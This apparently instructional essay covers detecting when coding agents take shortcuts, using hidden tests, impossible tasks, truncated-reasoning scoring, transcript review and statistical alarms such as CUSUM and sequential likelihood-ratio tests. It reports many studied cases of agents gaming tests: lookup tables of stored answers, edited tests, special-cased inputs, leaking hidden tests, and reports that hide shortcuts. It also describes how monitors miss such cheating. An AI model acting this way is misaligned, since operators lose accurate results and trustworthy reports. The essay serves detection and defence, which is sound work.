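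Penalising speed itself would do more harm. A developer who selected agents that rarely set off the alarm might end up with agents that take the same shortcuts and pad them with extra rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can hide a shortcut behind long and plausible reasoning, and extra rounds could serve the same purpose. It's better to judge the agent on what the inspection finds, and to inspect a few runs of ordinary length as well, so that padding a run doesn't guarantee that it escapes inspection.

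The overnight run is also quick to inspect, because the operator has to read only six rounds to find the change that made the program twelve times faster.

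## Checks that tell a real quick success from a shortcut

The operator may find the change behind the speed-up and still be unable to tell whether it is sound. A shortcut can look like sensible code, or depend on something outside the code, such as a results file left over from an earlier run. She needs checks that give different results for a real improvement and a shortcut. She needs more than one because a check that catches stored answers may miss a broken timing tool.

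### Tests the agent never saw

The simplest check is to hide some tests from the agent. The agent works with the visible tests, and the operator scores the finished program on both sets. A program that does the job should pass both, while one that merely fits the visible tests should do worse on the hidden ones.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covers one feature, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests try joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and each task has a reference program that passes everything. The measure is the gap

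Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores under all three methods of searching for a solution. Larger programs had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

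In one run, Codex had to write a compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and its own "compiler" just looked up the answers there. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded it because the table had a higher visible score.

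A gap doesn't prove that the agent cheated. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the parts didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but I would call this weak engineering. The operator should reject the program either way, but only the lookup table is a reason to distrust the agent's next result.

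Finding no gap between visible and hidden test scores is also limited evidence that a success is real. Hidden tests can miss the same faults as visible ones, and a copied answer that works will pass both. Hidden tests also stop being hidden if the operator reports the failures to the agent and lets it try again. Adding harder tests to the visible set does not reliably narrow the gap, since doing so cut it from 35 points to 9 on the database but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

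Hidden tests for the overnight task take almost no work to prepare, because last year's 365 daily files can be reused if the agent had no access to them.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An operator can also find out whether a model tends to take shortcuts by giving it a task with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so any pass must involve a shortcut. For example, an agent asked to write a function that recognises prime numbers might face a test that requires 7 not to be prime. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts another.

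GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of those drawn from programming contests. Some agents edited the tests, even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison was true.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports the newest rates, from a smaller experiment on the same principle. The experiment used 20 short Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts, under varying pressure and with or without a notice that a human would review its changes.

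| Model | Attempts that took a shortcut | Shortcuts clearly explained in the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

These rates partly measure how a model handles contradictory instructions. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling the agent to leave a contradictory test failing and report it. None of the seven models took a shortcut in the 280 further attempts.

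An operator can easily add such a sentence to her own instructions, though it may help less on larger jobs. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. On conflicting tasks from real projects, the rate was still 54% with strict wording, but it fell to 9% when the agent could also stop and flag the task for a human.

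Some of the project-based tasks are also flawed because their altered test files are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the project-based tasks, excludes 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Rates that include the broken tasks are less exact than they look.

A model's record on impossible tasks doesn't show what it did in a particular run, or how it behaves when an honest solution exists. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Model judges classified 57% of runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 21% for a Kimi model to 76% for an Anthropic Opus model. These verdicts are less certain evidence of cheating than a pass on an impossible task, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that never passes an impossible task is honest in general.

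A model may also take few shortcuts because it doesn't notice them. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to shortcuts and records separately whether an agent finds a clue and whether it acts on it. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models, and acted on fewer of those they found.

How often agents take shortcuts depends on the environment as much as on the model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) classifies 68% of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent passes on one set of software problems as reward hacking, compared with 13% on a set of command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5's rates were 73% and 1.5%. The rates on the software problems fell with the next releases, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The set-ups differed in whether agents could reach the internet or a project's history, where they may find answers. An operator whose agent has that access should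 be wary of assuming that only 5% of passing runs took a shortcut.

### How early the model could have answered

Because plausible reasoning can hide a copied answer, Wang and colleagues built a test called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, and published it in October 2025. It measures how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can obtain the reward:

1. Record the model's full written reasoning on a problem.
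2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length.
3. At each cut, force the model to answer immediately. For maths problems, do this five times.
4. Score the answers with the ordinary check and average the scores.
5. Plot the average against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve.

If r(x) is the average reward after a fraction x of the reasoning, the score is

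TRACE = ∫₀¹ r(x) dx.

With evenly spaced cuts, this is roughly the average of the values of r. For example, an honest model might score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning, for an average of 0.36. A model that copied a leaked answer might score 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.96. These numbers are invented, but the curves in the experiments had this general shape.

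A high score alone is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can also answer an easy problem early. TRACE therefore sets its threshold at the same model's average score before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards it for passing the check. If the trained model scores above that threshold on a problem, TRACE classifies the response as a shortcut.

The researchers planted four loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. The two in maths were the disguised answer and the scoring that accepted any negative number. In one of the two programming loopholes, the prompt contained the solution, with an instruction not to cheat and to admit any use of it. The other rewarded any program that contained the word "else".

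Tests compared TRACE with larger models that read the reasoning and judged whether it showed cheating. Both were scored by F1, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flagged answers that really were shortcuts, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. In one test with leaked maths answers, TRACE came close to 1 while the reading model levelled off near 0.7. On leaked programming solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the reading model below 0.1. The written reasoning was often made up to fit an answer the tested model already had, and its length did not help identify shortcuts either.

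TRACE even caught the models that reasoned normally and then added a minus sign, because the answers they were forced to give when their reasoning was cut off early were already negative. The scores could also help find an unknown loophole. When the researchers split responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them, it identified the disguised answers.

This evidence comes from small Qwen models and loopholes that the researchers planted. TRACE also needs written reasoning to cut short, so the researchers had to leave one small model out of that comparison because it had learned to skip its reasoning altogether. A model that reasons at length about easy problems gets a high score without cheating. If the model was already taking shortcuts before training, the threshold is too high and TRACE will miss some of them. Wang and colleagues expect that training a model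 to lower its score would teach it to hide shortcuts better.

*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work to a replication. It measures how early in its reasoning a model, if forced to answer, gives the same answer it ends with, which removes the need for a check. On 50 school maths problems, the typical response settled on its answer after 3% of the reasoning when the prompt contained the answer, and after 73% when it didn't. Given one random response of each kind, the measure would rank them correctly about 88% of the time. But the model was another small Qwen, and the hint was still in the prompt when the model was forced to answer, so early agreement is unsurprising. The paper treats an early answer as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

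Most operators can't run TRACE on a commercial agent, because models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash return only summaries of their reasoning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the model's internal gradients, which outside customers can't obtain either. A rough substitute is to save the files after every round and run the tests on each version. If the overnight program was already twelve times faster after round two, before the agent had opened the slow module, the operator should ask where the gain came from. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

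### Changing the conditions

If the operator suspects that the answer came from a particular source, she can remove that source or make it false. Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted a model's response as a shortcut if the model then failed. A false answer is a stricter test than a missing one, because if the model repeats it, the operator knows where it came from.

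The same idea works on a finished program. If the operator suspects that it returns stored outputs, she can change one record in an input file and check that the output changes in the same way as the old program's. If she suspects that the agent copied a faster version from another folder, she can hide the folder and run the agent again.

She should also run the program from a clean state by copying only the changed source files to a fresh machine and using the original tests and timing tool. Saved results, altered tests and a tampered clock then have no effect, although code that recognises the test inputs will still pass. Zhong and colleagues found the same limit when they made test files read-only and restored any that an agent had changed. Agents could no longer pass by editing the tests, but they could still write code that special-cased them. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating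 close to zero, but it also worsened results on the versions of the tasks that could be solved without cheating.

Removing a possible shortcut gives a result that is harder to interpret when the thing removed also has legitimate uses. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%, but some of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate material.

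An agent's results also vary from run to run, so a single failure without the suspected folder may be bad luck. At $2 a run, the operator could try three runs with the folder and three without for about $12. These runs would test only the folder, so they wouldn't rule out a shortcut she hasn't thought of.

### Repeating the measurement

An agent that tries many versions and keeps the one with the fastest timing will tend to report a gain even if none is faster than the original. Every timing contains some random error, and picking the fastest favors versions whose error happened to make them look faster.

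The size of this effect is predictable. Suppose n versions are all exactly as fast as the original, and their timing errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of them will appear faster by mₙσ on average, where

mₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here the integral runs over all values of x, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. If timings have a standard deviation of 2%, the apparent gains are:

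| Versions tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain with 2% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5% |

In the overnight run that stalled, the program went from 1.35 to 1.4 times its original speed between rounds 40 and 60, a gain of 3.7%. If the agent tried one version per round and kept the fastest, we would expect chance alone to produce the whole gain.

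The remedy is to time the chosen version again and ignore the timings used to choose it. If there was no real gain, the new timings will on average show none. Averaging sixteen new timings cuts the noise from 2% to 0.5%.

Selection also affects pass-or-fail checks. If an unreliable test passes a broken program 5% of the time, an agent that tries twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one pass. The same problem arises with whole runs when an operator starts twenty agents and looks only at the quickest. She should compare that run with the quickest from other groups of twenty.

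Repeating a test under the same conditions only removes random error. The lookup-table compiler would pass the same 97% of visible tests every time, and a clock that stops too early will do so again. Random error is also an implausible explanation for a twelvefold gain, so the operator repeats that timing on a clean machine with a different clock to see whether the result holds.

### Reading the transcript

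A transcript shows how an agent got its result, so it can show whether the agent cheated. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

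The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

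An agent's reasoning can reveal more than its final report. In Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks, agents recognised the conflict in their reasoning for 454 of 467 shortcuts, but explained it clearly in only 142 of the reports. In many of the others, they said only that all tests had passed, which was true. Agents don't always reason candidly, as the models trained to exploit leaked answers showed, so the operator should also read the commands and edits.

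Reviewers checking a quick success can look for ways agents have tried to cheat before. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat. The agents searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

Some of the search can be automated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector that looks for correct answers that the agent had not read anywhere and no executed step produced. It also uses a model to judge less obvious cases. Across 97 tasks, it found that Opus and Sonnet models had reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and a GPT Sol model in half of its runs. People reviewed all 63 cases it flagged from the Sonnet and Sol models and agreed with every one. The researchers also inserted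 correct answers into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs where nothing had produced the answer, and only 2 of the 45 where executed code had produced it.

Having a model monitor for shortcuts by reading the whole transcript is less dependable. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, these monitors caught 86–89% of shortcuts on contest problems but only 42–65% on real projects. One agent justified code that violated its task as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. The monitors were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

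Comparing runs makes shortcuts easier to spot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 detected 45% of shortcuts when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares thousands of actions from ordinary and impossible tasks. Edited tests and special cases stood out as separate groups, without anyone reading every transcript in full. An operator who asks a model to inspect a strange run should therefore also give it transcripts of a few normal ones.

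A suspicious action can be innocent. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) searches transcripts for patterns of cheating, but concludes that one pattern, which every model showed on one task, was probably ordinary engineering.

NIST judges whether a test result is valid by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This is useful in doubtful cases. Some agents, for example, found information in a project's history about later versions of the software. Even if nobody had forbidden this, their scores no longer measured the ability to fix bugs.

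Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on the operator's purpose. If the agent found and used a colleague's faster version of her program, she may have exactly what she wanted, but the run isn't evidence that the agent can speed up a program in six rounds.

### Inspecting the six-round run

The operator has a program that seems to run twelve times faster, and she starts with the checks that take the least time:

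| Check | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tests and timing tool with the originals | No changes | Any unexplained change, which voids the result until she reruns it with the originals |
| Read the six rounds and the changed code | A clear cause, such as reading a file once instead of once per record | Code that recognises test inputs, or no visible cause |
| Time both programs on a clean machine with a separate clock | Still about twelve times faster | Little or no gain, which points to saved results or faulty timing |
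| Undo the change that should explain the gain | The program becomes slow again | The program stays fast, so the gain comes from somewhere else |
| Compare outputs on last year's 365 daily files | All match | Any difference that her instruction doesn't allow |
| Run the agent again from a clean copy, for about $2 | The same honest idea, found again | No comparable gain in several attempts |

She can stop checking as soon as one check shows that the program is unusable, though she may want to know why it failed before she trusts the agent again. If the outputs differ only on the day the clocks went back, the agent probably made an honest mistake. If they differ on almost every day outside the test suite, it probably fitted the program to the tests.

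If the program stays fast after she undoes the change, she shouldn't assume the agent cheated. It may also have turned off a slow debugging mode, in which case the gain is real but the run isn't comparable to the twenty earlier ones.

Matching outputs would greatly lower her suspicion. In the earlier estimate, 30 of every 78 early successes involved a shortcut. Suppose a tenth of those shortcuts would still match on all 365 days, along with 95% of the other programs. That leaves 3 shortcuts and about 46 other programs, so the probability of a shortcut falls from 39% to about 6%. These rates are guesses. Matching outputs also can't rule out a false speed-up, because a program can produce perfect output and be no faster than before, so she still needs the clean timing.

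Running the agent again is the least informative check for the resources it takes. A second quick success may repeat the same shortcut, so the reviewer has to read that transcript too. If the second run is slower, the first agent may just have had a lucky idea, which would not make its program any worse.

She doesn't need an impossible task to decide about this program. But if she plans to give the same agent many more jobs, it would be worth adding a contradictory test to an old job and seeing whether the agent reports the contradiction or finds a way to pass.

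## How reliable an alarm is and where to set thresholds

The overnight operator can now write a criterion for each of the four signals. Before she relies on a criterion, she needs to know how often it would interrupt a healthy run and how often it would miss a bad one.

### False alarms, misses and rare trouble

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of troubled runs that don't. But an operator responding to an alarm wants to know what share of alarms come from troubled runs.

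That share depends on how common trouble is. Suppose an alarm misses 10% of troubled runs and fires on 5% of healthy ones. Over 1,000 runs it gives:

| Runs in trouble | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

The alarm is equally good in every row, but in the last row healthy runs are so numerous that 5% of them far outnumber all the troubled runs.

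Real failure rates vary about as widely. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used three public collections of agent runs, in which 52%, 58% and 83% of runs failed. On the live system described in *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026), only 26 of 347 tasks failed, and the best detector of abnormal runs reached an F1 of 0.17. An alarm will therefore look much better on a hard benchmark than on work the agent usually gets right.

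Published accuracy can also mislead because an alarm may detect hard tasks instead of bad runs. Researchers often score failure predictors by the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two software problems that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and uses each task's failure rate as its risk score gets 0.90 over the twenty runs, but it can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

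Predictors with published scores of 0.85 to 0.94 are common, but monitors given the first few turns scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when the researchers compared attempts by the same model at the same task. In replays of recorded runs, stopping runs early to save tokens for other tasks became worthwhile only when the predictor scored about 0.84 to 0.93. Prediction improved later in the run, at least for weaker models, and the overnight operator's signals appear late. She should still test an alarm on repeated attempts at one task before trusting its accuracy.

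### Checking every round

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds safe, but it may describe a single use of the test. If the harness applies the test in each of 200 rounds, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a healthy run is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If each round has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 60 rounds is 45%. Neighbouring rounds are often similar, which usually lowers this figure, but it can still be many times 1%. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in a related problem, detecting when a model that grades other models has changed its standards. Among streams where nothing had changed, an ordinary rolling test raised an alarm on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another.

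The operator could make each test stricter. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.025%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 rounds can't exceed 5%, even if the rounds are dependent. But a strict test of single rounds misses weak evidence that persists for twenty rounds, which is a pattern stalled runs often show.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that adds up evidence as it arrives. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is in a troubled run than in a healthy one. For the six-round success, the ratio was 0.6/0.05 = 12. Wald's test multiplies the ratios from successive rounds:

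Λₙ = [p(x₁ | trouble) / p(x₁ | healthy)] × … × [p(xₙ | trouble) / p(xₙ | healthy)].

If the rounds depend on each other, each probability must account for the earlier rounds. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the test raises an alarm when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α and declares the run healthy when Λ falls to β/(1 − α). It continues while Λ is between these bounds. With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the upper bound is 0.9/0.01 = 90 and the lower bound is 0.1/0.99 ≈ 0.10. The bounds are approximations, but if the probabilities are right, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 1/90, or about 1.1%.

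Suppose an agent's files return to an earlier state in 2% of rounds when the run is healthy and in 20% of rounds when the agent is stuck in a loop. Each round with a return multiplies the ratio by 10, and each round without one multiplies it by 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82. Returns in both of the first two rounds would raise the ratio to 100 and set off the alarm. If the first 12 rounds had no returns, the ratio would fall to 0.09 and the test would classify the run as healthy.

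Wald's test assumes that a run is either healthy throughout or in trouble throughout, so it would pass the overnight agent in round 12, long before the agent began undoing its own edits. Removing the lower bound doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio would fall to about 0.0001 by round 45, and the returns in rounds 46, 52 and 58 would raise it only to 0.014.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954, E. S. Page published a method for detecting a change partway through a process. It adds the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and sets the sum back to zero whenever it would become negative:

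Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[p(xₜ | trouble) / p(xₜ | healthy)]).

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Because of the reset, a long healthy stretch can't cancel out later evidence of trouble. In the overnight run, each return adds 2.3 and every other round subtracts 0.2:

| Round | 45 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 57 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

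With a threshold of log 90, or 4.5, the alarm goes off in round 58.

The reset also gives a healthy run a new chance of a false alarm in every round. Over n rounds, the false-alarm rate is at most n × e⁻ʰ, so guaranteeing a rate of no more than 5% over 60 rounds requires a threshold h of about 7.1. If the agent kept returning to the same state every six rounds, an alarm with this higher threshold would go off in round 70, and the extra twelve rounds would cost about $19. The bound is conservative, so the operator can often use a lower threshold if she has enough earlier runs to set it from.

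The usual delay in detecting a change grows only with the logarithm of how rare false alarms must be, provided the change is large enough to detect (*Trivium*, 2026). In this example, making the false-alarm guarantee ten times stricter adds about eight rounds to the delay.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies Page's method to agents without needing to know in advance what a failure looks like. A small model learns from healthy runs to predict the next step. Each step then adds z − κ to the sum instead of the logarithm, where z measures how far the step was from the prediction and κ allows for ordinary variation. The monitor keeps separate sums for the agent's text, its uncertainty and its tool use, and acts on the largest.

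On runs of a small model, the alarm caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. Dubey also tested much simpler checks, which recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that it had made every required call. These caught 96% of failures with no false alarms. Dubey had written them after looking at the failures, but they still caught 93% in 120 new runs, again without false alarms. They are the better choice wherever a task has something to recompute, though a check with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%.

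### Alarms that allow constant checking

A test is anytime-valid if its false-alarm limit holds over the whole run, however often the operator checks and whenever she stops. Wald's ratio test becomes anytime-valid if she ignores the lower bound and sets the upper one at 1/α, where α is the false-alarm limit. For a 1% limit, the upper bound is 100.

This is because the ratio in a healthy run behaves like money in a fair game. In the file example, its average multiplier per round is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for yes-or-no events and shows that the rounds don't have to be independent. But the probability of a return in a healthy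 run must never exceed the assumed 2%, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, applied this idea to agents. A second model scores the run after each step, and the test compares how probable the scores so far are in failing and in successful runs:

Mₜ = p(s₁, …, sₜ | failure) / p(s₁, …, sₜ | success).

These probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimate them from earlier runs with known outcomes. Because the estimates may be wrong, they set the threshold from the highest values that M reached in a separate set of successful runs instead of relying on 1/α.

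The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on all six datasets, but the limit sometimes had to be high for the test to catch many failures. On questions that require combining several facts, the test with a 40% limit caught 78% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. On a set of maths problems, stopping the flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about 14% of the correct answers. The rival methods needed over 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

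The guarantee assumes that the earlier runs have correct labels and come from the same mix of tasks, models and settings as the new ones. It also doesn't limit how often the alarm misses a problem. According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), such guarantees no longer apply when an agent produces the data and the evaluator used to judge it. The limit may still hold in that case, but it is not guaranteed.

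Simpler methods can do nearly as well. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used earlier labelled outputs to set one fixed threshold on the second model's score. Their method was competitive with E-valuator on maths problems and harmful conversations, and raised its alarms earlier. A version of E-valuator that did rely on 1/α exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on one model. An operator with a good signal and enough labelled runs can therefore start with a fixed threshold.

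### Adding signals together

Suppose 5% of runs are in trouble, which is odds of 1 to 19. Two signals appear, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 5. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 20, so the odds become 20 to 19 and the probability of trouble is 51%. If the weaker signal adds nothing to the stronger one, the odds become 5 to 19 and the probability is 21%.

Two signals are independent here if, within healthy runs and separately within troubled ones, seeing one doesn't make the other more likely. Spending and repetition probably aren't independent, since an agent that redoes work also spends more. An evaluator who has seen only the finished program is more likely to add new information.

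Dubey measured the overlap between two detectors on 1,002 episodes with planted failures. One caught 645, the other caught 429, and 372 were caught by both. If the detectors had been independent, both would have caught about 276 of the same failures. Acting when either fires would catch 702 failures, but if each had a 5% false-alarm rate, this could interrupt up to 10% of healthy runs. Requiring both to fire would interrupt fewer healthy runs but catch only 372 failures.

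Combining signals is more useful when they fail on different problems. In another of Dubey's tests, a model judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases where the agent's context had been corrupted. The cumulative-sum monitor caught all the corrupted cases.

The safest way to combine signals is to divide the share of earlier troubled runs in which they appeared together by the share of healthy runs in which they did. If there are too few runs to estimate this ratio, the operator should use the likelihood ratio of the strongest signal alone.

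### Thresholds from earlier runs

An operator can set a threshold at a percentile of healthy runs, but should calculate it from the highest value each run reached rather than from the values of single rounds. Twenty healthy runs of 60 rounds contain 1,200 rounds, and about 12 of them exceed the 99th percentile for single rounds. If those 12 fall in different runs, an alarm set at that percentile would interrupt more than half of the runs.

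If she sets the threshold at the highest of twenty healthy runs, a new healthy run has on average a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. Her particular twenty may have been unusually calm, though. Sadhuka and colleagues give the number of healthy runs needed to be confident that the false-alarm rate is at most α:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

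| False-alarm rate at most | Healthy runs needed |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

With her twenty runs, the operator can't claim a 1% false-alarm rate for any threshold based on them alone.

The runs also have to match the new one closely. When Dubey moved a monitor from one small model to another on the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its scores were about as informative as guessing. It worked well after being retrained on the second model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a cumulative-sum rule developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 deteriorating conversations on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. In the paper's ordinary conversations, performance declined from the first turn, so the start of a run may not be a healthy baseline for the rest.

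Dubey's monitor needs about 15 healthy runs. An operator with fewer can start with checks that don't need healthy runs for comparison, such as whether the agent changed the tests or skipped a required step. She can also cap spending at what she can afford to lose, and use a cheap trial run to estimate the cost. Meanwhile, the harness can record when a statistical alarm would have gone off, without intervening, and she can label those runs afterwards. Even an accurate alarm needs a pilot before it is allowed to intervene, because intervening can disrupt healthy runs. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) propose a pilot of 50 tasks in *The Intervention Paradox*.

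### A rule against long runs that its designer switched off

Deng's study shows how much depends on the outcomes used to set a threshold. It covers eight days of one agent system doing real work such as programming, web searches and writing documents. The software labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and adds a warning to the agent's context when the sequence matches one of these rules:

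| Rule | Tasks in which it fired | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more exploring steps in a row | 146 | 98.6% |
| Type of step changes more than 60% of the time | 88 | 95.5% |
| 3 or more executing steps in a row without verifying | 54 | 96.3% |
| Exploring exceeds 55% of exploring and executing steps | 50 | 96.0% |
| Planning in the second half | 32 | 93.8% |
| Last five steps all of one type | 14 | 100% |
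| 12 or more steps in total (switched off) | 43 | 100% |

The last rule assumed that long runs were failing. Deng switched it off after finding that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% overall. The limit on exploring rose from 8 steps to 12 because 8 to 12 exploring steps in a row made almost no difference to success.

Deng doesn't explain who or what judged a task successful. If a task counted as a success when the agent reported finishing it, a long run that ended in a confident mistake would count too. The study also omits the number of tasks behind the 97.4%. The figure could come from 37 successes in 38 tasks, and a result at least that good would occur about a fifth of the time even if long runs succeeded no more often than the rest.

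In the study's second dataset, 2,000 public runs on software problems, successful runs were shorter by contrast, averaging 16.0 steps against 30.1 for failed ones. Neither comparison holds the task fixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. They found that the length a run had reached by its tenth turn helped predict failure across tasks but was almost useless for comparing attempts at the same one. Like a fixed limit on spending, a limit on length may therefore mostly stop work on hard problems. Switching the rule off was probably right, but the 97.4% is weak evidence that long runs are healthy.

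The warnings are just as hard to judge. After Deng introduced them, success rose from 88.1% to 94.3% and average token use fell by 44%, but the tasks may also have changed. At least one warning appeared in 193 of the 246 later tasks, and 96.4% of those succeeded, compared with 86.8% of the rest. The warnings may have been false alarms in runs that would have succeeded anyway, or they may have rescued runs that would have failed. Deng would have to withhold warnings at random to find out. Some counts also conflict. The rule about 12 exploring steps in a row fired in 146 tasks, but only 143 of all 347 tasks contained even three in a row.

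### When reviewers stop responding

People who get many false alarms tend to respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them. Hospital staff, whose patient monitors often go off needlessly, call this alarm fatigue. Reviewers of agent runs probably react the same way, though I am extrapolating from other work.

Alarm fatigue can cause reviewers to catch fewer troubled runs with a more sensitive alarm. Suppose a team supervises 1,000 runs a month, 10 of them in trouble, using the alarm from the start of this section. The alarm correctly flags 9 troubled runs and falsely flags about 50 healthy ones. If the reviewers get tired and open half of the alarms at random, they catch between four and five of the troubled runs. A stricter threshold might miss 30% of troubled runs but fire on only 1% of healthy ones. The reviewers would then get about 17 alarms, and if they opened them all, they would catch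 7 troubled runs.

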